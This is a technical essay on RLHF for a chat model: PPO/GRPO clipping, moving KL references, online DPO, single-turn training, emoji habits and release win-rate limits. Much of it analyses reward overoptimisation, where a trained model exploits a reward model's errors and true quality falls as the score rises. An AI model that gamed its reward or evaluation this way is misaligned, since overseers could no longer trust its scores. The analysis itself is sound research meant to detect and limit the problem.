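Clipping restrains the updates made from a single batch of replies. The next batch starts from a new $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so the permitted changes compound. If a token's probability starts at one in a thousand and rises by 20 per cent per batch, it exceeds one in ten after 26 batches without passing the clipping range in any of them. If training makes only one update per batch, clipping has no effect, because $\rho_t$ equals 1 when the update is computed. DeepSeekMath made only one, and *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which describes a vision model trained in the same way, reports that clipping was never active. Nie and colleagues do not report how many updates Meta makes per batch.

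The importance correction has a cap that keeps a few tokens from dominating an update, but the correction does not limit how far the model can drift over many small updates.

With a fixed reference model, the KL penalty restrains the model's total movement in a round, because the penalty depends on how far the model has moved since training began. A large enough gain in reward will still outweigh the penalty.

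Meta's reference model is not fixed. It is an exponential moving average of the initial model and the intermediate versions saved during training. Zhang and Ba use the same idea and update the reference parameters by

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

The penalty now depends on how far the reference lags behind the current model. If every update moved the parameters by the same amount in the same direction, the lag would settle at the distance covered in $1/(1-\eta)$ updates, or 100 updates for $\eta = 0.99$. After 1,000 updates, a fixed reference would be 1,000 updates behind, but the moving one would be only 100 behind. For small movements, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the penalty would be about a hundredth as large with the moving reference. A moving reference therefore limits how fast the model moves much more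 than how far it moves in total.

Updating the reference model during training can help. In Zhang and Ba's experiments, replacing a fixed reference with a moving average raised the average score on seven sets of search questions from 31.2 to 34.8 per cent. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a fixed reference made a collapse in response length more likely in mathematics training. But in both cases a program could check the answers, so the reward did not become less reliable as the model moved further from its starting point. A reward model fitted to preferences does become less reliable as the chat model moves away, and Meta keeps its reward model fixed throughout a run while the reference moves. DeepSeekMath describes a safer method for repeated training, which resets the reference only at the start of each round and also retrains the reward model on fresh samples.

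A company that uses a moving average as the reference model should also record the chat model's KL divergence from the model at the start of the round. If training slows near the end, the moving reference catches up with the chat model and the KL divergence between them falls towards zero, even though the chat model may be far from where it started.

### GRPO against online DPO

Meta ran an A/B test comparing a GRPO model with an online DPO model that had the same starting point and training data. The GRPO model had 1.52 per cent more engagement breadth. Nie and colleagues give no confidence interval and no figure for engagement depth. In seven of Meta's eight release tests after launch, the margin of error on breadth was smaller than 1.52 points, so the gain is probably real if this test was of similar size.

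Nie and colleagues suggest that GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the replies, which gives a more detailed signal than one pair. In the sea captain example, online DPO would not use the question or "Well done", whereas GRPO would make the question somewhat more likely.

Lanchantin and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. They tested a version of online DPO that pairs every correct reply with every incorrect one, and it performed about the same as using a single random pair. Their test used mathematics problems, though, where a reply is either right or wrong, so the extra pairs could not show that one good reply was slightly better than another. On chat, online DPO did slightly better than GRPO overall, leading on AlpacaEval with both language-model judges and on Arena-Hard with one of them.

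GRPO is also more sensitive to the reward model's errors because it uses the size of the scores. If the reward model mistakenly gave the joke 20 points instead of 2, the group's average would rise to 5, and the question's advantage would drop from 0.39 to −0.46. Training would then make the question less likely, even though it is a good reply. Online DPO would still use the same pair.

Another possibility is that the GRPO model moved further from its starting point. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would test this, but Nie and colleagues report no divergence for either model. They say other design choices can matter more than the loss. For example, training on recent prompts instead of old ones raised breadth by about as much as changing the loss did, and raised depth by far more.

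### Training only the last reply

Whichever loss it uses, Meta trains the chat model only on the final reply to a fixed conversation, so Meta does not have to simulate the user's next message.

The simplification leaves out part of what changes when the chat model changes. Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of conversation histories that arise when users talk to model $\pi$. A company wants high reward on the histories that its new model will produce,

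$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)],$$

but single-turn training draws $x$ from the histories of an earlier model and keeps them fixed. It takes no account of how a reply affects the rest of the conversation.

Suppose the reward model scores a teasing joke highly at the fifth turn of a chat. It will probably score similar jokes highly at the sixth and seventh turns too, because an earlier model wrote the preceding replies in the training data, and they contain few such jokes. After release, the new model writes every reply in the conversation, so the user gets one joke after another. Each reply would have scored well in training, but the conversation as a whole is tiresome. Training also undervalues a question that draws out an interesting story, because much of the question's value lies in later turns that training never reaches.

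Nie and colleagues acknowledge that fixed histories may not match what the current model would produce, but report that the method still works with recent prompts and short rounds. In the example, the next round's histories would contain the repeated jokes and annotators could mark them down, though this correction would come a round late, after users had already seen the jokes.

### Habits that survive a corrected reward model

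Fixed histories also make Meta's emoji experiment harder to interpret. The number of emoji per reply more than doubled during training, even though Meta had hidden emoji from the reward model. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to copying from earlier turns.

Copying alone can explain why the model used emoji, but not why it used more of them over time. The prompts came from the same set of histories throughout the run, so a fixed tendency to copy would have kept average emoji use constant. Training must have strengthened the tendency. If the reward model favoured the excited wording that often accompanies emoji, GRPO or online DPO would have reinforced the emoji along with the rest of the reply.

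The update rule can also change a model's habits even when the reward contains no information about quality. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with random rewards. They found that clipping increases in a token's probability makes a model's choices more predictable, while clipping decreases in probability makes them less predictable. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token at 90 per cent can rise to 100 per cent without being clipped, but a token at 1 per cent reaches the limit at 1.2 per cent. If earlier turns have made an emoji the most likely next token, a more predictable model will use it more often. This is only a possible contributor to Meta's result. Park and colleagues worked on mathematics, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting findings about what random rewards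 do and whether clipping explains it. Clipping also has no such effect if training makes only one update per batch.

Two further tests would help separate these causes. Meta could remove emoji from the histories as well as from the reward model's input. If the count then stopped rising, the emoji in the histories would be necessary for the effect. Meta could also keep the original histories and replace the reward scores with random numbers. A similar rise across several such runs would point to the update rule. Nie and colleagues report neither test.

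The experiment shows that an unwanted feature can spread even when it is hidden from the reward model. The problem can also grow between rounds, because emoji in this version's replies become part of the histories used to train the next one. Meta therefore cleans its training prompts with a program that removes or reduces overused phrases and repairs Markdown, the markup for bold text and lists. Unclosed or broken formatting had been common; Nie and colleagues put the figure at 37 per cent.

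Cleaning makes training prompts less like real conversations. A model trained only on histories without emoji is never trained to write a plain reply when earlier turns are full of them. Nie and colleagues do not say whether the program edits users' messages as well as the chat model's. Editing only the chat model's turns seems safer, since a user who likes emoji may want replies in the same style. A company could also keep some uncleaned histories and penalise the unwanted habit directly in the reward, as Meta did with overlong replies.

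## Why true quality rises and then falls as the model moves

Rejection sampling, online DPO and GRPO all make high-scoring responses more common. Best-of-n sampling does the same without training and is simple enough to analyse exactly, so it is useful for working out how much true quality a reward model of a given accuracy can add, and what kind of error turns the gain into a loss.

### Selection by a noisy score

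Suppose the true quality of the possible responses to a prompt follows a bell curve, and the score equals quality plus an independent error that also follows a bell curve. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and quality. For two random responses, the difference in score and the difference in quality have the same correlation $\rho$, and the reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. On a suitably scaled plane, the two differences define a point that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The signs disagree in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arccos\rho$. Pairwise accuracy is therefore $a = 1 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which rearranges to

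$$\rho = \sin\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

On live-chat pairs from December, Nie and colleagues reported accuracies of 0.546 for the November reward model and 0.669 for its successor. These imply correlations $\rho$ between score and true quality of about 0.14 and 0.51. The best of four draws from a normal distribution averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and selecting by score gains a fraction $\rho$ of that. Best-of-4 would thus add about 0.15 standard deviations of true quality with the older reward model and 0.52 with the newer one. A 12-percentage-point rise in accuracy therefore makes the gain about three and a half times as large.

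This arithmetic is illustrative, and Meta did not measure these gains. The correlations are also probably too low, because annotator disagreement lowers the measured accuracies.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model has an exact formula. Rank all possible responses by score, and let $u$ be the selected response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random response is equally likely to have any $u$, while the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is

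$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If no two responses have equal scores, this holds for any prompt and any reward model. The table gives the divergence and the average gain in true quality (in standard deviations) under the same bell-curve assumptions.

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gain, perfect score | Gain, accuracy 0.669 | Gain, accuracy 0.546 |
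|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.64 | 0.47 |

In each column the gain is nearly proportional to the square root of the divergence. For the perfect score, the gain is about 1.3 times the square root, and noise multiplies the gain by $\rho$. Gao and colleagues showed that this kind of noise never reverses the gain, so overoptimisation requires a different kind of error.

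### Errors that can reverse the gain

True quality may rise and then fall because a few of the reward model's errors are enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if such errors are independent of quality, and quality itself has much lighter tails, then raising the minimum score for accepting a response eventually returns average quality to its starting level. A high score usually means a good response at moderate thresholds, but at extreme ones it almost always means a huge error, and responses with huge errors are no better than average.

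A KL penalty does not prevent overoptimisation. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than $t$ points is $1/t^3$, so errors above a million points occur once in $10^{18}$ responses. A chat model that produced such errors once in 100,000 responses would raise its average score by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the same rise would require 50 nats.

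Real reward models do not seem to have errors like these. Kwa and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A chat model that used the best of these in 1 per cent of its responses would have moved more than 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it does not rule out larger errors elsewhere.

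Kwa and colleagues prove that, for independent errors with light tails, true quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. But their result concerns where quality ends up, and quality can still fall along the way. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 10 standard deviations to the score of one random response in 1,000. Best-of-100 sampling seldom includes an overrated response, and it gains about 2.3 standard deviations of true quality on average. Best-of-1,000 includes at least one 63 per cent of the time, and the average gain drops to 1.4. With 100,000 samples, about 100 are overrated, and the reward model picks the best of those, so the gain recovers to 2.5. No company would draw that many samples, so in practice it would see the fall but not the recovery.

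*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that under best-of-n, average true quality changes direction at most once as n increases. In this example it changes direction twice, so the theorem cannot hold for every pattern of errors.

Experiments by Khalaf and colleagues show how few errors it takes to cause a decline. In one, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and set the scores equal to true quality, except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5 per cent, best-of-n did noticeably worse from about $n = 50$ than a softer rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring responses. This is because best-of-4 selects from the top 5 per cent only 19 per cent of the time, whereas best-of-50 does so 92 per cent.

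An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect a fault like this, because only one random pair in 400 has both responses in the top 5 per cent. A reward model that reversed the order within that group but made no other mistakes would still score 99.75 per cent.

The errors in that experiment depend on which response the reward model is scoring, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence of this kind explains the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all other responses perfectly. Working through the example gives these averages:

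| Responses kept | Average true quality |
|---|---:|
| All | 0.00 |
| Score above 0 | 0.56 |
| Score above 1 | 0.74 |
| Score above 2 | 0.57 |
| Score above 3 | 0.34 |

An accurately scored response needs a true quality above 3 to pass the last threshold, and such responses are very rare. Mediocre responses are common and can pass if they happen to be scored too high, so they make up nearly all of the responses kept.

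In a training loop, a reward model's errors depend on how unfamiliar a response is to it, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) provides evidence that this contributes to the decline in quality. When several reward models were used to choose answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $n$, the number of candidate answers, and then fell. When the researchers penalised the scores of unfamiliar responses, accuracy kept improving. These problems have known answers, so the decline cannot be an artefact of using a gold reward model as the judge.

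### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues provided the formulas that later work on overoptimisation usually starts from. Their 2022 experiments used models that are small by today's standards. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers kept 10 per cent of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter chat model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and measured the average gold score.

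Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let $R(d)$ be the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that the gains followed

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for each method and can vary with the reward model. The best-of-n law passed an unusually demanding test. They chose its form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

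If the reward model's only error were normally distributed noise, the best-of-n gain would be nearly a straight line in $d$, with slope $\alpha$ and with $\beta$ close to zero. The $\beta$ term bends the line downwards. Gao and colleagues think it mostly reflects responses outside the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, which suggests that they scored unfamiliar responses more accurately. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size.

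True quality peaks where the slope of $R$ is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

In an invented example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for reinforcement learning. True quality peaks at $d = 2$ under best-of-n, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about 147 samples. Under reinforcement learning it peaks at $d = e^{1.4} \approx 4.06$, or about 16.4 nats.

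| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Best-of-n gain | Reinforcement-learning gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 8 | – | 0.64 |

The last best-of-n entry is blank because reaching 64 nats would take about $10^{28}$ samples. Under the best-of-n law, the whole gain in true quality is gone when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, whatever the constants. In reinforcement learning, this happens at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak.

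Both curves are flat near the top, so stopping somewhat early loses little true quality. In the example, best-of-n at 2 nats achieves 91 per cent of the peak gain. Finding the peak is harder, especially in reinforcement learning, where its position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the best-of-n peak would move from 4 to 6.25 nats, but the reinforcement-learning peak would move from 16.4 to 54.6. A small error in fitting the early part of a run can therefore produce a large error in the predicted stopping point. Meta used past releases, not a fitted curve, to set its limit on reward-model win rates.

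The reinforcement-learning law also fails for very small movements. The rate of improvement it predicts becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero. Gao and colleagues say the law probably does not hold there, but the alternatives they tried predicted the rest of the curve less well.

The divergences in the table can't be used to compare how hard the two methods have optimised. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, and some of that movement is unrelated to reward. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the chat model and to overoptimise it. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.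 A limit in nats that works for best-of-n therefore can't be used to set a safe limit for GRPO.

With the same reward model, a 6-billion-parameter chat model started with a better gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less. Both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence, so the larger model did not overoptimise sooner.

These laws describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave very differently. Gao and colleagues show the responses selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an explanation of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored this explanation above the correct answer, which illustrates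 that the curves measure agreement with another reward model.

### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also reports it in IPO and SLiC, two related methods that use different loss functions on the same kind of preference pairs. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trying seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method and size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

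Win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. When the penalty was weak, the models usually peaked about a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, and further training made them worse while their divergence kept growing. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or no decline with IPO. With only 256 test prompts, a single win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about six points. The pattern is more convincing than any one result because it recurred across methods and model sizes, and in a different model trained on a public dataset of helpful and harmless replies.

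The reinforcement-learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The data support a peak followed by a decline but cannot show which formula is right.

DPO can move a chat model towards bad responses because its loss constrains the probability of uncompared responses too weakly. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, which the starting model gives equal probability. One annotator prefers A to B, and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. The model can achieve this by giving each a probability of 50 per cent, or by making both extremely rare and almost always answering C, which no annotator has seen. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so probability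 can shift to many responses that no one has judged. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods they tested gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Length was one feature the models exploited, especially the smaller ones. Correcting for it did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. In DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model's implied rewards ranked preference pairs had little or no relation to its win rate, so accuracy could not be used to anticipate the decline.

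These results show that a DPO stage needs its own stopping rule. Because they come from training on a fixed set of pairs, they do not establish where online DPO would peak. Keeping the stage small, as Meta does, reduces the risk of overoptimisation.

### How much further more comparisons allow

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, but they could not find a clean law relating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues gave such a law for the gain that a given dataset can support.

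Their theory imagines a large collection of possible responses whose true qualities are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$, which represents how far comparisons made for one prompt help with others. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the average gain $\Delta$ in true quality satisfies

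$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the divergence, the starting model chooses without knowing quality, so the quality of its choice follows the bell curve. A standard inequality then limits how much a model $K$ nats away can raise the average. For every positive $t$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

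A set of $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses. It provides no information about other responses, so their expected quality remains average. On average, at most $2pM$ of the responses in the data suit the prompt. Even if their quality were known perfectly, a chat model could do no better than choose the best of about $2pM$ draws from a bell curve. The expected advantage of the best draw grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

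Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large datasets and divergence budgets, a suitable procedure can achieve at least $1/\sqrt{2}$ of the bound, even when the labels are noisy. The procedure takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compares every pair to obtain a full ranking, and chooses the best from a random group of about $e^K$ of those that suit the prompt.

The bound does not imply that quality declines. The proof that the bound is nearly attainable uses a reward model that gives every response its expected quality given the comparisons, so a response that no one has compared gets an average score. With such a reward model, a higher expected score always means higher expected quality, and moving the model too far brings no further gain but does no harm. Real reward models extrapolate, and may give an unfamiliar response a very high score. This difference fits the finding that penalising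 unfamiliar responses can stop the decline.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the bound slowly. If $p = 1$, so that every comparison is relevant to every prompt, and divergence is not the limit, the bound is 3.77 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.16 with 300,000. That is a 37 per cent increase from 500 times as much data, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add only 21 per cent. When comparisons transfer poorly between prompts, early increases in data raise the bound proportionally more. With $p = 0.005$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons doubles it. If the gain grew with the square root of $M$, the same increase in data would make it 22 times as large.

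To test this, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The table gives the share of variation in those peaks that each of four curves explained ($R^2$). The noisy labels were random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, and about a third of them contradicted the gold model's ranking.

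| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, the predicted curve had an $R^2$ of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the largest. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n by reweighting the sampled responses to imitate KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

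The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. For the smallest proxy the two are indistinguishable, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fits very slightly better. Statistical tests favoured the predicted form, $\sqrt{\log M}$, only with the larger proxies and exact labels. Each curve also had two adjustable constants, so a good fit supports the shape of the law but not the size of the bound. Because the curves were fitted to the height of the peak, they test only indirectly whether the divergence at the peak grows at the theoretically recommended rate.

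The datasets grew by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the dataset of 600 comparisons covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000 prompts. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of covering more prompts, and a company that collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see a different curve. The gold scores also did not follow the bell curve that the theory assumes. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, which would leave less to gain from extreme selection.

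Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences, training of the chat model itself, or adaptive data collection, in which earlier results influence which responses people compare next. Adaptive collection matters most for a company that improves its model in rounds. The proof requires the pairs to be chosen without any information about quality, but after one round of training the responses come from a new chat model, which earlier comparisons have already made more likely to produce good ones. People can then compare responses that the original model would rarely have produced. The logarithmic limit applies to a dataset collected in one go, and it may not limit the total gain over many rounds.

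## Choosing how far to move in one round

Scaling laws can't predict where true quality will peak precisely enough for a company to know when to stop a training run. The company has to judge from measurements of checkpoints, the versions of the chat model that it saves during training. Meta relies mainly on the reward-model win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the new model's response higher than the current model's response to the same prompt. Meta set its limit on this rate after one disappointing release, V12.

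### The V12 release

V12 came out on 25 November 2024, a month after V11, which had raised engagement breadth by 4.5 per cent and depth by 18.2 per cent. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored V12's response above V11's 70.7 per cent of the time, the highest win rate of any version. But in the A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05 per cent and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for breadth was about −0.4 to 0.5 per cent, so V12 clearly brought no large gain in breadth. The interval for depth was −5.6 to −0.2 per cent, which only just excludes zero, so the evidence that V12 reduced depth is weak.

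However, V12 won only 43.7 per cent of the time on Meta's internal traffic, which comes from staff and vendors chatting with the model. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chat model towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably, and that V12 had overfitted to user traffic. They describe this win rate and the earlier one inconsistently, in one place as results on two sets of prompts and in another as results from reward models trained on two kinds of traffic. If the first description is right, V12 had learned habits that scored well only in ordinary users' conversations. If the second is right, two reward models disagreed about V12, and at least one of them was wrong.

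Since then, Meta's rule has been to aim for a win rate of 60 per cent and stay below 65 per cent. Meta also treats an unusually high win rate, or a large gap between the two win rates, as a warning of overoptimisation.

### Testing the rule on eight releases

The results for all eight releases after launch allow a rough test of the rule. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
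|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| V8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.4 | 3.5 |
| V9 | 53.6 | 59.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| V10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| V11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 4.5 | 18.2 |
| V12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| V13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | 2.1 | 19.4 |
| V14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| V15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

A strict limit of 65 per cent on the win rate on user traffic would have blocked V12, but also V11 and V14, the two releases with the largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues write that V13, V14 and V15 all kept to the limit, but V14 exceeded it by three points. Without V12, the correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the gain in breadth is 0.85. The correlation covers only seven releases, but it suggests that a higher win rate was a good sign until it reached the high sixties.

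Elsewhere, Nie and colleagues mention keeping win rates below 70 per cent. That limit fits the table better because it excludes only V12. However, one failure isn't enough to establish where the danger begins, and any limit between 68.1 and 70.7 per cent would fit equally well.

The gap between the two win rates distinguishes V12 more clearly. It was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and at most 6 for any other release. V12 was also the only version that clearly lost to its predecessor on internal traffic. A limit on this gap would still be based on the same single failure, but it would not require Meta to reject its best releases.

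V12 may also have failed for a reason unrelated to step size. Nie and colleagues cite "failure of the V12 experiment" as a reason for keeping user-signal models out of direct reinforcement learning, which suggests that V12 was trained on them directly. If so, a biased reward may have caused the failure, and a smaller step in the same direction would only have reduced the damage.

They also mention aggressive emoji use in V12, but their figures do not support this. Emoji appeared in 16.7 per cent of V12's responses, compared with 15.9 per cent for V11 and 20.2 per cent for V10. V12 might have used more emoji in each response that had any, which these percentages would not show.

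Meta uses a pairwise reward model as a check on the pointwise one, but it did not detect the problem with V12. It scored V12 above V11 on 66.8 per cent of user prompts, which was higher than the 64.0 per cent for the successful V14.

Still, some evidence supports the rule. V13, with a win rate of 58.8 per cent, produced the largest gain in depth of any release. If V13's test compared it with V12, recovering V12's loss would explain only about three points of the 19.4. Meta also released a new version roughly every three to six weeks, so a step that is too small delays some improvement by only a few weeks, while a step that is too large can use up a whole round. A limit of 65 per cent makes sense as a trigger for closer checks by people. It would then have flagged V11, V12 and V14, and Meta could still have released the two good ones.

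### What a win rate measures

If we treat a win rate $w$ as a Bradley–Terry probability, it corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(w/(1-w))$. This is 0.41 points at a win rate of 60 per cent and 0.88 points at V12's 70.7 per cent.

A win rate of $w$ over the old model can also be compared with best-of-$n$ sampling from the old model, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If one more response is drawn separately, each of the $n+1$ responses is equally likely to have the highest score, so the selected response beats the extra one with probability $n/(n+1)$. Setting this equal to $w$ gives $n = w/(1-w)$. The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ also works when $n$ is not a whole number.

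| Win rate | Bradley–Terry difference | Equivalent $n$ | KL divergence (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 1.9 | 0.16 |
| 70.7% | 0.88 | 2.4 | 0.30 |

Even a small amount of selection can break Meta's limit. Drawing two responses from the old model and keeping the better-scoring one produces a win rate of 66.7 per cent.

V12 probably moved much further than 0.30 nats, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward. A win rate sets only a minimum for how far the chat model has moved. Any model that wins 70.7 per cent of the time against its starting point must have moved at least 0.27 nats. But suppose training makes the chat model open every reply with a phrase that it used to use once in a million replies. That alone moves it 13.8 nats, and if the phrase doesn't affect the score, the win rate stays at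 50 per cent. A company that watches only the win rate would not notice that every reply now begins in a way the reward model has almost never seen.

An average win rate can also hide a large change on one kind of prompt. A chat model that wins 95 per cent of the time on a fifth of the prompts and about 51 per cent on the rest has an overall win rate of 60 per cent, Meta's target. On that fifth, its win rate is equivalent to best-of-19, or 2 nats. Developers should therefore break down win rates by language, conversation length and type of request.

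A reward-model win rate also doesn't predict how often people will prefer the new model. Before launch, Meta had annotators compare each version from V2 to V7 with the one before it. They chose the new version 51.3 per cent of the time on average, while the average reward-model win rate was 56.3 per cent. Some of the difference comes from ordinary disagreement between annotators, which pulls human win rates towards 50 per cent. But V4 had the lowest human win rate of the six versions, 50.2 per cent, despite having one of the highest reward-model win rates, 57.4 per cent.

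Win rates are also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 independent prompts, a win rate near 65 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about three points. The margin for the difference between two such win rates is about four points, so V12's 70.7 per cent and V14's 68.1 per cent would be indistinguishable. Nie and colleagues do not report how many prompts they used. Using about 8,700 prompts would reduce the margin for a single win rate to one point, with little extra effort because no one has to judge the responses. The true margins are wider if many prompts come from the same conversations.

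### Limiting the divergence directly

A win rate doesn't measure how far the chat model has moved, so a company should also measure the model's KL divergence from where it started the round. The company can then either penalise divergence during training or set a budget in nats and stop when the divergence reaches it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that these are mathematically equivalent if the penalty has the right weight. However, the right weight changes from round to round.

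Suppose a reward model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. If training fully optimises the objective with a fixed reference model and a penalty of weight $\tau$, the average score rises by $s^2/\tau$ and the chat model moves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{s^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the divergence is 50 nats. If the next round's reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, the same penalty weight gives 200 nats. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't keep the spread constant between rounds, so a company that reuses last round's weight may take a much larger step than it intended. Setting a divergence budget avoids this, because the company adjusts the weight until the divergence matches the budget.

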